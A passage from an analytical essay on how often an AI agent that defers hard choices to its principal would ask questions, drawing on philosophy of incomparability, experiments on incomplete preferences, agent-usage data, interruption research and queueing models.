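Raleigh objects that the argument against Completeness depends on assuming a principle that is no more secure than Completeness itself. The principle is a form of transitivity: if A+ is better than A, and A and B are equally good, then A+ is better than B. If both this principle and Completeness hold, the judgments about the pie, the sorbet and the cream in the dessert example cannot all be right.

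The standard argument keeps transitivity and gives up Completeness. We could just as well keep Completeness, conclude that the pie and the sorbet are equally good, and give up transitivity. Or we could deny that a fully rational person would make these judgments about the desserts. Raleigh cites Donald Regan, who thinks she should say only that she is uncertain how the desserts compare.

The usual defense of transitivity is that a person who violates it can be led through a series of trades, each of which looks fine to her, until she has paid to end up where she began. Raleigh notes that these arguments assume Completeness, so they can hardly tell us which of the two to give up. He himself leans weakly towards keeping transitivity. (There has also been a dispute about whether the argument's two main premises conflict with each other. Carlson, in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011),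 answers that changing one of them removes the conflict.)

The objection that hard cases are really ties could reduce how often the agent asks more than any of the others. If it is right, the deferral rule never applies to those cases, and the agent can toss a coin. But tossing coins could leave the agent worse off. It could swap the pie with cream for the sorbet, because they are tied, and then the sorbet for the plain pie, because they are tied too, and lose the cream. The same could happen if the options were incomparable. In either case, the agent can avoid this loss by remembering what it has given up, without asking its principal.

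If Regan is right instead, the principal is uncertain how the options compare, and her agent probably is too. The agent would then keep asking, except where it could learn more on its own.

### What the agent can observe

A unanimity trigger does the same calculation whatever makes the weightings disagree, and Boot makes a similar point about people. He argues that even if parity exists, it guides a person no better than incomparability would. In both cases, neither option's reasons outweigh the other's, and the final choice depends on her will.

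The philosophical dispute matters much more for Chang's rule, which sends only cases of parity to a person. If Broome is right that every hard case is a vague one, her rule never sends any. Flanigan and Halstead conclude from epistemicism alone that there are no cases of parity, even if hard cases are not vague. Suppose a musician, Elton, only just counts as creative and a singer, Freddie, only just fails to. Then Elton is more creative than Freddie, although nobody can tell, so they were never on a par. If Chang is right that all hard cases are cases of parity, her rule sends every one of them to a person. A designer who adopts her rule therefore cannot estimate the number of questions without first taking a side in the dispute. If the AI instead asks whenever no ranking can be found, the designer needs to know only how often that happens.

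## What experiments find about how often people cannot rank options

In experiments by economists and philosophers on how often people cannot rank two options, the headline figures range from about 2% to 98%. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers count. Some report the share of people who failed to rank at least one pair, and others report the share of pairs that people failed to rank. Only the share of pairs can be used to estimate how often an AI would ask, because that rate is a share of choices. The share of people who fail at least once grows with the number of questions each person answers, even if the questions get no harder.

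Researchers also detect gaps in different ways. Some let people say that they cannot rank the options, and count how often they do. Others infer a gap from behavior, such as reversing an earlier choice, paying to postpone a choice, or leaving it to chance. Inferred rates can include gaps that people don't notice, but they can also include choices people make by mistake, out of boredom, or because they like leaving things to chance.

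### Saying "I don't know" about simple gambles

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) gives the clearest stated rate, from online experiments with more than 1,300 people, 639 of them in the main one. Each gamble paid one sum if Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another if it was not. People compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles, for a total of 50 comparisons. In each comparison, they could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say "I don't know how I rank" them.

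Giving people a reason to answer honestly is difficult. If the experimenter tossed a coin after every "I don't know", people who enjoy a coin toss would say it too often. Nielsen and Rigotti instead used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, and paid people according to what the estimate implied about gambles they had not been asked to compare. Saying "I don't know" left that comparison out of the estimate, so people had a reason to state a preference when they knew it and to say "I don't know" when they didn't.

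In the main experiment, 39% of people said "I don't know" at least once. Across all participants, however, people gave that answer in only 2.1% of comparisons with one reference gamble and 3.3% with the other. Those who ever gave it did so an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons, and at most 17 times.

If everyone had the same 2.7% chance of being unable to rank the options in each of the 48 comparisons between different gambles, about 73% of people would have been unable to do so at least once. Only 39% were, because these cases were concentrated in a minority of people. An agent that asks at a given average rate across its users could therefore ask some of them several times as often as others.

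In 41 of the 48 pairs of gambles, neither gamble pays at least as much as the other in both cases. If an agent with a dominance trigger treated the two payoffs as separate dimensions, it would ask about all 41 pairs (85%), roughly thirty times as many as people said they could not rank.

Nielsen and Rigotti chose most of the gambles to be hard to rank for someone who thinks the chance of a verb is about one in three, so randomly chosen gambles might produce an even lower rate. Some of the "I don't know" answers may also be noise, since just under 1% of people gave that answer when they compared a gamble with itself. But people mostly said it about gambles that were far apart and reported ties between gambles that were closer together, so they seem to have distinguished being unable to rank two gambles from finding them equally good.

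To test whether the doubt came from not knowing how likely a verb was, Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with about 300 new people and told them the odds. The share who said "I don't know" at least once was 37%, nearly the same as the 39% when people did not know the odds. Most of the doubt seems to be about how much risk to accept, so an agent could not remove it by looking up the probabilities.

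### What happens when information is missing

Nielsen and Rigotti also gave 200 new people five comparisons, all of which hid some of the payoffs behind the unknown amounts x and y. The share who could not rank the gambles varied enormously:

| Comparison | Could not rank |
|---|---|
| Two identical gambles, each with one unknown payoff | 3% |
| Same unknown payoff in both, but one gamble otherwise pays more | 3% |
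| Same known payoff in both, but different unknown ones | 36% |
| First pair with payoffs written as formulas in x and y | 48% |
| Second pair with payoffs written as formulas in x and y | 51% |

Of the people tested, 76% could not rank the options in at least one of the five comparisons. The average rate per comparison was 28%, but that figure depends on the mix of two easy comparisons and three hard ones. A different mix could have produced almost any figure from 3% to 51%.

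These rates are a poor guide to conflicts of value, because people lacked a fact that an agent might be able to find out. The treatment is more useful as a check on the main experiment. Many people said "I don't know" when they had good reason to, so the 3% for simple gambles is probably not low just because people dislike admitting doubt.

### Reversed choices

The 98% figure includes both stated and inferred cases where people could not rank two gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti had the people in the main experiment compare the same gambles in a separate round where they had to pick one. When people had stated a clear preference in the round with four answers, they picked the other gamble in the forced round 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti call this "indirectly revealed" incompleteness, and 95% of people showed it at least once.

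The best evidence for their reading is that reversals were most frequent on the comparisons where other people said "I don't know". The correlation was 0.83 for one reference gamble and 0.80 for the other. Forcing people to choose also made them less consistent. Choices that formed a circle made up 4.0% of forced choices and 1.7% of the clear preferences people stated when they could decline to rank.

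But ordinary mistakes could produce similar figures. If a person has complete preferences but gives the wrong answer 7.5% of the time, her two answers to the same question will differ about 14% of the time. Over the roughly 45 clear preferences that a typical person stated, she would almost certainly reverse at least one. An error rate of 7.5% is plausible, because even when one gamble paid more whatever the word turned out to be, people failed to rank it higher 11% of the time.

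The correlation doesn't rule this out, since people probably make more mistakes on close or confusing comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they cannot separate hidden gaps from stochastic choice, which is random variation in a person's preferences or answers from one moment to the next. So the 14% is better treated as a mixture of gaps and errors than as the rate at which an AI would defer, and the 95% adds little to it.

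An agent that tried to infer gaps in its principal's preferences from her past behavior would have the same problem, and it could use only the choices she happened to face. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, joint work with Daniel Cajueiro, Ribeiro (2025) finds that testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference becomes computationally hard when the observer cannot pick the menus.

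### Bets on which shape is larger

A stricter method is to look for answers that no one with complete preferences should give. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) showed 218 Toronto students a pair of shapes in each of 12 rounds. Betting on the larger shape could win them 30 Canadian dollars. For each shape, the students stated what known chance of winning the prize they would accept in place of a bet on it, giving either one number or a range.

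The computer then drew a lottery with a random chance of winning. If that chance was above the range, the student got the lottery, and if it was below, she got the bet. If it was inside the range, a coin toss decided between them. In another question, she chose which of the two shapes to bet on, or mixed the two bets in any proportion.

Giving a range doesn't prove that someone has a gap in her preferences, because they might be complete and she might like to hedge. But hedging can't explain every range. Suppose she gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes.

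1. When the lottery has a 55% chance of winning, she lets a coin decide between it and the bet on the left shape. If her preferences are complete, she must find this coin toss at least as good as the lottery.
2. By the same reasoning, she finds a coin toss between the lottery and the bet on the right shape at least as good as the lottery.
3. If she likes to hedge, an even mixture of the two coin tosses must also be at least as good as the lottery.
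4. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so an even mixture of the bets has a 50% chance. Mixing that equally with the 55% lottery gives a 52.5% chance.
5. She would therefore find a 52.5% chance at least as good as a 55% chance, which makes no sense if she wants the money.

The argument fails at its first step if her preferences are incomplete. She may be letting the coin decide because she cannot rank the bet and the lottery, rather than because she finds the coin toss as good as the lottery.

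The students gave at least one range in 40.7% of rounds. In 23.2% of all rounds, they gave a range but their answers still fitted complete preferences with a liking for hedging. That leaves 17.5% of rounds, which Halevy and colleagues attribute to incomplete preferences. Among students who passed all three easy check rounds, the figure for the other nine rounds was 14.5%. About 73% of all students gave answers in at least one round that did not fit complete preferences, even allowing for hedging, but only 19% did so in five or more.

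Halevy and colleagues regard their rate as a lower bound, because someone with incomplete preferences can still give answers that fit complete ones. The rate could also be too high, because their test assumes a weak form of transitivity, and some of the rounds that did not fit might reflect intransitive preferences instead. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that departures from transitivity and from completeness appear together in its data. Careless use of the sliders is a less likely explanation, because the students took longer over the rounds that did not fit.

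One comparison in the experiment bears directly on choices with several dimensions. Halevy and colleagues included a pair of squares, which can be compared by the length of a side, and a pair of rectangles with practically the same areas, which require combining two lengths. Students bet on the larger square 58% of the time and on the larger rectangle 55% of the time, so the two pairs were about equally hard to judge correctly. But answers failed to fit complete preferences in 28% of rounds with the rectangles, against 19% with the squares. Half the students treated the squares as an even bet, while only 18% did so with the rectangles. The extra dimension seems to have made some students unable to rank options that would otherwise have looked tied.

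As with the two carrots, though, the question about the shapes has a correct answer that an agent could find by measuring them. The one-in-six rate therefore applies best to choices where the agent cannot find out the important facts.

### Letting chance decide

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) had people choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or leave the choice to a random device. About half of them behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. A liking for randomness could explain some of this behaviour, so Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment in which randomising cost a small amount.

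According to the summary in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), half of the people who used the random device more than once were never willing to pay for it, which fits a gap in their preferences. About a third were always willing to pay, which fits liking randomness. If repeated use was as common in the second experiment as in the first, about a quarter of all participants showed a gap by this stricter standard. We cannot work out from this share of people how often an AI would defer without knowing how many choices each person faced.

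The same caution applies to several older figures that Nielsen and Rigotti collect. Cubitt and colleagues found that 87% of people were unsure at some point when they worked through lists of choices, and Agranov and Ortoleva found that 50 to 75% randomised in a way that suggests they could not rank some of the options. In these lists, one option gets better in small steps while the other stays the same, so anyone who has a range in which she cannot rank the two will eventually reach it. The figures suggest that most people have such ranges, but they are weak evidence of how often everyday choices fall inside them.

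### Paying to put a choice off

The experiment closest to an agent's shopping tasks used real headsets. Costa-Gomes and colleagues picked five with similar prices and different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. They showed people all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide later, at a small cost.

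Of the 154 people in the second group, 35% deferred at least once. The average across everyone was 3.8 deferrals on 26 menus in one experiment and 4.8 in another, or about one menu in six. As with the gambles, a minority did most of the deferring. Those who deferred at all did so on nearly half the menus, and eight people deferred on all or almost all.

Deferring cost £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second, but people paid only if the computer drew that menu and they won a headset, so the average cost was less than a penny. Deferring always saved the effort of choosing, so some people may have deferred out of laziness. People in the first experiment could also try the headsets before their final choice, which gave even those who could already rank them a good reason to wait.

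People sometimes deferred for reasons other than being unable to rank the options. The first experiment included menus with a single headset, where there was nothing to compare, and 58 people deferred on at least one of them. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these people out of the analysis. Including them raises the share who deferred at least once from 35% to about 53%, but makes it less certain that a deferral means someone could not rank the options.

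The people who could defer were more consistent when they did choose. Of these people, 71% made choices without cycles, compared with 57% of those who had to choose every time. This fits the idea that people deferred on the menus they could not rank, although those who deferred also had fewer chances to contradict themselves.

Some deferrals may have been ties. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) measured ties by letting 138 people choose as many options as they liked from menus of gift cards. Anyone who chose everything on a menu got one option at random, so choosing everything made sense only for someone who didn't mind which they got. People chose both options on 16% of two-option menus. An agent that mistook ties for an inability to rank would ask about these menus too. But people had no way to report that they couldn't rank the options, so some of the 16% may have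 come from people who couldn't and were content to let chance decide.

In a later experiment, which Halevy and colleagues cite, Gerasimou again compared people who could defer with people who could not. Those who could not defer chose less consistently. Halevy and colleagues object that such designs leave too many other explanations open, including unstable preferences, a wish to stay flexible and the effort of working out what one wants.

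### Asking people about law and art

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested the small-improvement argument on ordinary people, using a version of Raz's example. They asked 99 people to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist. People could answer that the legal career was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. Next, they added two extra holidays to the legal career. Finally, they asked people to compare the legal career with and without the extra holidays.

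Of the 99 people, 42 said that law was neither better nor worse than art, and 33 of those said the same with extra holidays added to the legal career. Only 20 also said that the holidays made the legal career better, which completes the pattern that the argument needs. About 16% of 105 people gave the full pattern for a choice between going out with friends and doing sports. In a control version with two similar law firms, one of 97 people did.

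Only one person in five gave the answers of someone with a gap in their preferences, even though philosophers chose this pair as a model of incomparability. That figure probably misses some people. The other 13 who stayed neutral may have thought two days too few to matter, or may have repeated their earlier answer without much thought. Messerli and Reuter describe the full pattern as a failure of transitivity, but a person with incomplete preferences would also give these answers.

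They also asked how much one career would have to improve before people chose it, this time comparing law with architecture. Of 155 people, 71 ranked neither career above the other, and on average they wanted about nine extra days of holiday before they would choose the improved one. This suggests that an option can improve noticeably before people choose it over the other. But the scale ended at 21 days, so people could not answer that no number of days would be enough.

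### Why the rates could be too low or too high

Experiments with money bets probably understate how often people cannot rank options when their values conflict. Both bets pay in dollars, so someone who is unsure can fall back on a rule such as taking the higher average payoff. People have no such rule for weighing a friend's birthday against a work deadline. Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that some people rank gambles by such a rule, and they expect more cases where people cannot rank the options when those options differ on several dimensions.

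A 1988 experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues, which Cailloux and Destercke cite, supports the same conclusion. It used options that differed on more than one criterion. When 104 people chose directly between two options, 48% picked one particular option. Another 170 people filled in a missing value to make the two options equally good, and only 12% of their answers favored that option. If the two groups were alike, at least 36% of people would rank the pair differently depending on the method. Reversals with the simple gambles were much rarer, at 14%. But the 36% estimate comes from only one pair, and a biased method could also produce the difference.

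By contrast, the way researchers select pairs tends to raise the measured rate. Most of an agent's choices are easy, like choosing between a good headset and a broken one. Experiments leave out most of these because researchers learn little from them. If one in ten of the choices an agent tests were as hard as those in the headset menus and the rest were easy, a rate of one in six on the hard choices would come to less than 2% overall.

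The experiments record only which options people themselves cannot rank, so they leave out the questions an AI would ask because it is unsure what its principal wants.

The table sets out the main rates. "People" means the share who showed the behavior at least once.

| Study and task | Evidence | People | Choices | Use in estimating a firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rigotti, simple gambles | Stated | 39% | 2.1–3.3% | Simple trade-offs in a single currency |
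| Nielsen and Rigotti, unknown payoffs | Stated | 76% | 28% on average, from 3% to 51% | Choices with missing facts that the agent cannot find |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, reversed choices | Inferred | 95% | 14% of clear preferences | None directly, because it mixes gaps with errors |
| Halevy and colleagues, shapes | Inferred | 73% | About 17.5% | Choices that turn on unclear facts |
| Cettolin and Riedl, known against unknown odds | Inferred | About half | No rate | None without a rate per choice |
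| Costa-Gomes and colleagues, headsets | Inferred | 35% | About one menu in six | Shopping among similar products with different strengths |
| Gerasimou, gift cards | Stated ties | 71% | 16% of two-option menus | Extra questions if the agent mistakes ties for gaps |
| Messerli and Reuter, law or art | Inferred from three answers | 20% | One pair per person | Major choices already known to be hard |

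## From a firing rate to questions and hours

Turning a firing rate into a number of questions requires counting the choices, and the count depends on what counts as one choice. An agent rewriting a document could weigh alternatives at every word, at every action such as opening or editing a file, or just once, when it settles on a plan.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, shows how far apart these counts are. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and other documents on the user's computer. In a typical session, the user sends about four prompts. On average, the agent takes around ten actions and writes 2,400 words after each prompt. A firing rate of 3% therefore gives very different results for the same session depending on whether it is applied to prompts, actions or words.

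| What counts as one choice | Choices per session | Questions at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| A word | About 9,600 | 288 |
| An action | About 40 | 1.2 |
| A reply to a prompt | About 4 | 0.12 |
| A plan for the whole session | 1 | 0.03 |

The true firing rate would differ between the rows, because picking a synonym is rarely as hard as picking an approach. People in the experiments on gambles and headsets compared whole options, so the rates from those experiments fit a choice between approaches better than a choice between words.

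A reasonable unit is a point where the alternatives lead to results that the principal could tell apart and might care about. The order in which an agent opens three files would not count, but the choice of which supplier to contact would. Counting only plans would miss most of what the agent decides. When Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

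People do seem to find more to object to in larger units. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

### Counting prompts on Android phones

Phone designers faced the same problem over a decade ago. Android apps need permission to use data such as the phone's location, and a prompt at each use would let people judge each request in context. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified Android to record every permission check, so they could find out how often such prompts would appear. Thirty-six people used phones running this version as their main phones for a week.

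The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Many were trivial. For example, background apps checked the state of the network about once every three seconds. Wijesekera and colleagues then counted only requests for the permissions that earlier researchers thought should require a prompt, which covered location, browsing history, and reading and sending text messages. That left 11,598 requests per person per day. Only 5,111 exposed any data, since the others did things like check whether Wi-Fi was on.

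This filtering removed about 95% of the requests, but the rest would still have produced 213 prompts an hour, day and night. Wijesekera and colleagues concluded that this was far too many.

Asking once for each combination of app and kind of access would have cut the number of prompts much further. Only 91 apps used these permissions, for four kinds of access, so there were at most 364 combinations across all the phones. One prompt for each would have been bearable. But Wijesekera and colleagues rejected the approach iPhones used, which was to ask only the first time. Someone who lets an app see her location while she is using it may be surprised that it keeps checking when the screen is off. Her single answer can cover thousands of later requests that she may not have had in mind when she gave it.

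At the end of the week, the participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made one of these requests. They would have blocked 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. Multiplying 35% by the 5,111 daily requests would not reliably estimate how many requests people wanted to refuse each day, because the researchers chose the screenshots to cover a variety of apps and permissions, whereas location alone made up nine-tenths of the daily total.

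The method also works well for a deferral rule. A designer can let an agent run for a week, log its choices, and apply the trigger to the log without showing anyone a question. That would measure the firing rate and the number of choices using the same unit, and show whether a few repetitive choices account for most of the questions, as location requests did on the phones.

### How many choices agents make

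No public data set counts the kind of choice that matters here. The nearest substitute is the number of tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or reading a file. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who agreed to share their logs. They contain 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about 9 calls per prompt and 110 per session. Anthropic's figures imply a similar number of actions per prompt but only about 40 per session, because its typical session has fewer prompts.

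*Codified Context* (2026) reports that over 70 days, the agents on a software project took 16,522 turns on their own, or about 236 a day. The turns included exploring files, calling tools and reviewing plans.

All of these figures can overstate the number of real choices, because a call that only looks something up may involve no trade-off that the user would care about. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, more than 45% of tool calls were shell commands, mostly for handling files and managing versions of the code, and many of the rest were reads and searches. The figures can also be too low, because a single edit can settle several trade-offs at once.

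The number of agents per person matters as much as the number of choices per agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). In the week before June 11, 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time, and most of the others never had more than two. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% never ran more than one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI's staff are not typical, since they know the tools well and face no limits on use.

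In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code's most common reason for stopping to consult the user was to present a choice between approaches, at 35% of such stops. This is a share of stops, not of choices, so it isn't a firing rate. The approaches also may not have been incomparable, since one may have been clearly better by user standards the agent didn't know. The figure does show that questions of roughly this kind are already a normal part of working with an agent, although Baumann and colleagues find that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification.

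### Choices too fast to hand over

Some choices come up so often that asking about them is impractical even at a low firing rate. The planning software in Wang's self-driving car picks a path from a set of candidates at every time step by adding up weighted scores for goals such as safety and comfort. If it did this ten times a second, it would make 36,000 choices an hour, and a firing rate of one in a thousand would still produce 36 questions an hour.

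Even a single question would be useless, because the answer would arrive too late. At 30 metres a second, the car covers 60 metres while the driver spends two seconds answering. A lower firing rate would reduce interruptions but would not give the driver more time to answer.

People settle these trade-offs in advance. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the results are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk. Similarly, once policymakers have fixed the settings of a rule for allocating donated livers, the rule automatically ranks the patients for each new organ. A deferral rule could sensibly apply to the choice of settings, where there is one question and plenty of time to answer it.

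### A day with ten agents

This illustrative estimate assumes that one person runs ten agents, that each agent tests 200 choices a day, and that she takes two minutes to answer a question. It uses two firing rates, the 3% that people reported for simple gambles and the one in six inferred from choices between headsets and shapes.

**10 agents × 200 choices × 3% = 60 questions, or 2 hours**

**10 agents × 200 choices × 1/6 = about 330 questions, or 11 hours**

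The first result would take up a quarter of an eight-hour working day, and the second would take more than the whole day. Both would be much lower with fewer agents or fewer tested choices.

| Agents | Choices tested by each | Questions a day | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 60 to 333 | 2 to 11 hours |
| 1 | 200 | 6 to 33 | 12 to 67 minutes |
| 1 | 20 | 0.6 to 3.3 | 1 to 7 minutes |

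A person who runs ten agents is a heavy user. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one agent, so ten agents working an eight-hour day amount to 80 agent-hours. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 agent-hours a day in June 2026, while the median employee ran 2.5. The lower rows of the table are more realistic for most people for now, although the heaviest users' hours were growing quickly.

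For one busy agent, 200 choices is plausible if every action counts as a choice. That is the number of actions in five typical Claude Code sessions, or in slightly less than two of the longer sessions in *SWE-chat*. If only one action in ten involves a real choice, the figure should be 20.

The firing rates are probably too high for an agent's ordinary work, which includes many easy choices. But two minutes per answer may be too short, because under the deferral rule the agent asks only about choices it could not rank. If each answer takes ten minutes, even 60 questions take ten hours.

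For comparison, Anthropic says developers using Claude Code face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day from its permission prompts. The top row of the table would roughly match that load, but the questions would be harder to answer, and it is unclear whether people would keep reading them.

### What one question costs

With the interruption cost included, the full price of a question has three parts:

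**cost of a question = answering time + time to resume the interrupted task + added errors**

Estimates of the time to resume range from a few seconds to almost half an hour, mainly because researchers measure different things. Psychologists use "resumption lag" for the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the original task. In laboratory tasks, it is usually a few seconds. For *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, González and Harris (2005) followed 24 office workers through their days. When people returned to interrupted work on the same day, they did so after about 25 minutes on average.

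The 25 minutes measure how long the original task sat waiting, which matters if it is urgent. People often mistake that figure for the time it takes to refocus. The office workers typically did more than two other pieces of work before they returned, and much of that work needed doing anyway, so they did not lose 25 minutes of work.

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) studied interruptions that are more like an agent's question. They logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks, including their email and instant-message alerts. When an alert made people switch tasks, they spent nearly 10 minutes on the switch and another 10 to 15 minutes getting focused on the original task again. Here too, some of the delay came from people looking at other things once they had stopped working on the task. An agent's question could have the same effect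 even if answering it takes a single click.

Other results suggest that some interruptions don't slow people down much. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people answer emails in a simulated office job. Some worked undisturbed, while others were interrupted by phone calls and instant messages. Not counting the time spent on the interruptions, the interrupted groups finished in less than 21 minutes, compared with almost 23 for the undisturbed group, and their work was no worse. But they reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. They seem to have made up for the interruptions by working faster, and we can't tell from a session of about 20 minutes whether people could keep that up all day.

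How many errors a question causes depends on the work it interrupts. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave 300 people a task whose steps had to follow a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled how often people lost their place afterwards, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. So even a question that is quick to answer can cause errors if it arrives in the middle of a sequence.

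The best-known evidence from real work comes from hospitals. Westbrook and colleagues (2010), in *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*, observed 98 nurses in Sydney as they gave 4,271 doses of medicine. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7% increase in clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. The study was observational, so part of the increase could be due to difficult patients, who may cause both interruptions and mistakes. The laboratory results make it unlikely that such patients explain the whole increase.

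There is less evidence about supervising AI. Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry* describes a study in which overseeing AI predicted 12% more mental fatigue and 19% greater information overload. People were more productive with two AI tools than with one, and slightly more productive with three, but their productivity dipped when they used more than three. These are correlations, and they may arise because people in demanding jobs use more tools.

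With these ranges, any estimate of the time each question takes is partly guesswork, but an example shows how the parts add up. Suppose an answer takes two minutes, getting back to work takes one, and one question in a hundred leads to a mistake that takes an hour to fix, which adds an average of 0.6 minutes per question. Each question then takes 3.6 minutes, so 60 questions take 3.6 hours, rather than the 2 hours spent on answers alone.

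Adding longer recovery times in the same way would be misleading. Sixty questions spread over eight hours arrive one every eight minutes. Someone who needs ten minutes to get back into her own work would never do so, and answering questions would in effect become her job. The loss would then be the work she had given up, because extra questions would no longer interrupt anything and each would take only the time needed to answer it.

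### Waiting for an answer

A question also costs the agent time, because it may have to wait. How long it waits depends on how close the person is to her limit. Suppose that questions arrive at random, that answering one takes two minutes on average but varies randomly, and that she does nothing else. She can then answer 30 questions an hour, and a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from asking to receiving an answer:

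**average time in hours = 1 ÷ (answers possible per hour − questions per hour)**

With 20 questions an hour, the wait is 1 ÷ 10 of an hour, or 6 minutes. With 27, it is 1 ÷ 3 of an hour, or 20 minutes. The wait more than triples when the number of questions rises by about a third, even though she still has six free minutes in the hour. This happens because questions sometimes arrive in bunches, and someone who is almost always busy has little spare time to clear the backlog.

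Uneven answer times lengthen the wait. If every answer took exactly two minutes, the wait at 20 questions an hour would fall from 6 minutes to 4. If instead nine questions in ten took one minute and the tenth took 11, the average would still be two minutes, but the wait would rise to 8.5 minutes. A deferral rule could easily produce this mix, with many small questions waiting behind a few hard ones.

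In the ten-agent example, 60 questions over eight hours come to 7.5 an hour, with a wait of less than three minutes. But 333 questions come to almost 42 an hour, which is more than she can answer, so the formula no longer applies. By the end of the day, she would have answered 240 and left 93 unanswered.

An agent may stop working while it waits for an answer, so it asks no more questions in that time. That keeps the queue short but wastes the agents' time. If each of the ten agents stops whenever it asks, and the times between its questions also vary randomly, the average wait settles at 7.5 minutes. The agents then spend about a third of the day idle and get through roughly 1,300 choices instead of 2,000. The person spends over seven of her eight hours answering. Because there can never be more than ten unanswered questions, the length of the queue can hide these delays.

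### Several agents sharing one person

Agents can keep working after they ask a question. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that work for one person, each with its own task. Each agent is missing one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept, but also has some independent work that it can do without that information.

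Time passes in short periods. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the missing information, do a unit of independent work, or wait. It can also send the person a question and carry on while the question is pending. If it then finds the answer itself, it withdraws the question. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each.

The model counts four costs:

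- a delay cost for every period in which a task remains unfinished, which is higher for urgent tasks
- a cost for each search
- a cost for notifying the person of a question, even if the agent later withdraws it
- a cost for each answer, which represents the person's time

The aim is to minimize the expected total. Counting the burden of being notified separately from the burden of answering fits the research on interruptions, where an alert can disrupt people even if they don't respond.

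For a single agent, the number of failed searches determines when to ask, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain it, and that if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but after four failures the next has only about a 4% chance. An agent with no other work should search until asking is the better option.

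An agent that has other work can do better by asking sooner. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, and needs the person's answer half the time. An otherwise identical agent that still has a unit of independent work should ask at once, because it can do that work while the person answers. The person then has to answer 75% of the time, although the total cost is as low as possible in both cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

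With several agents, it matters whose question the person answers first. A simple system would score each question on the agent's own task, such as its urgency, and put the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score of this kind is always optimal. In their example, the person is always available, and a search has a 75% chance of settling task A, which is urgent, but only a 10% chance of settling task B, which is less urgent.

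With only these two tasks, she should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for starting with B. Then a third task, C, arrives. It is not urgent, but only she can settle it. Although A and B are unchanged, she should now start with B, for a total of 7.36 compared with 7.65. If she started with A, both B and C would probably have to wait for her. If she starts with B, A's search will probably succeed in the meantime, and she can go straight on to C.

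An exact solution would require considering every combination of the tasks' states, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as tasks are added. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem exactly only for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. They compare the cost of a pair that shares one person with the cost of the same two tasks when each has its own person. The difference is the added cost of sharing one person's attention, and their method sums these differences to estimate the cost of each possible move.

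They tested the method on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, and never more than 1.87% above. Its average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task without searching, and 29% lower than that of having each agent search once before it asked. Coordination itself reduced the cost by only 1.1%, measured against a method that ignores how the tasks delay each other, although this reduction grew to 12% in larger simulations with 48 tasks.

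Another test ran the method with language-model agents that chose suppliers for a manager, whose answers were scripted. When searches were expensive, the method cost 11% less than the one that ignores shared delays if the manager was available in only a quarter of the periods, and the same if she was always available. The 11% is an average over only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely between them, but the model itself predicted a saving of about 9%.

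The model leaves out much that makes questions a burden for people. It assumes that the person always answers correctly and never gets tired, and that her fiftieth answer has the same cost as her first. The agents also need estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often she is available. When the researchers gave the method wrong estimates, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in the worst case it was 10% too high.

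### When no search can settle the question

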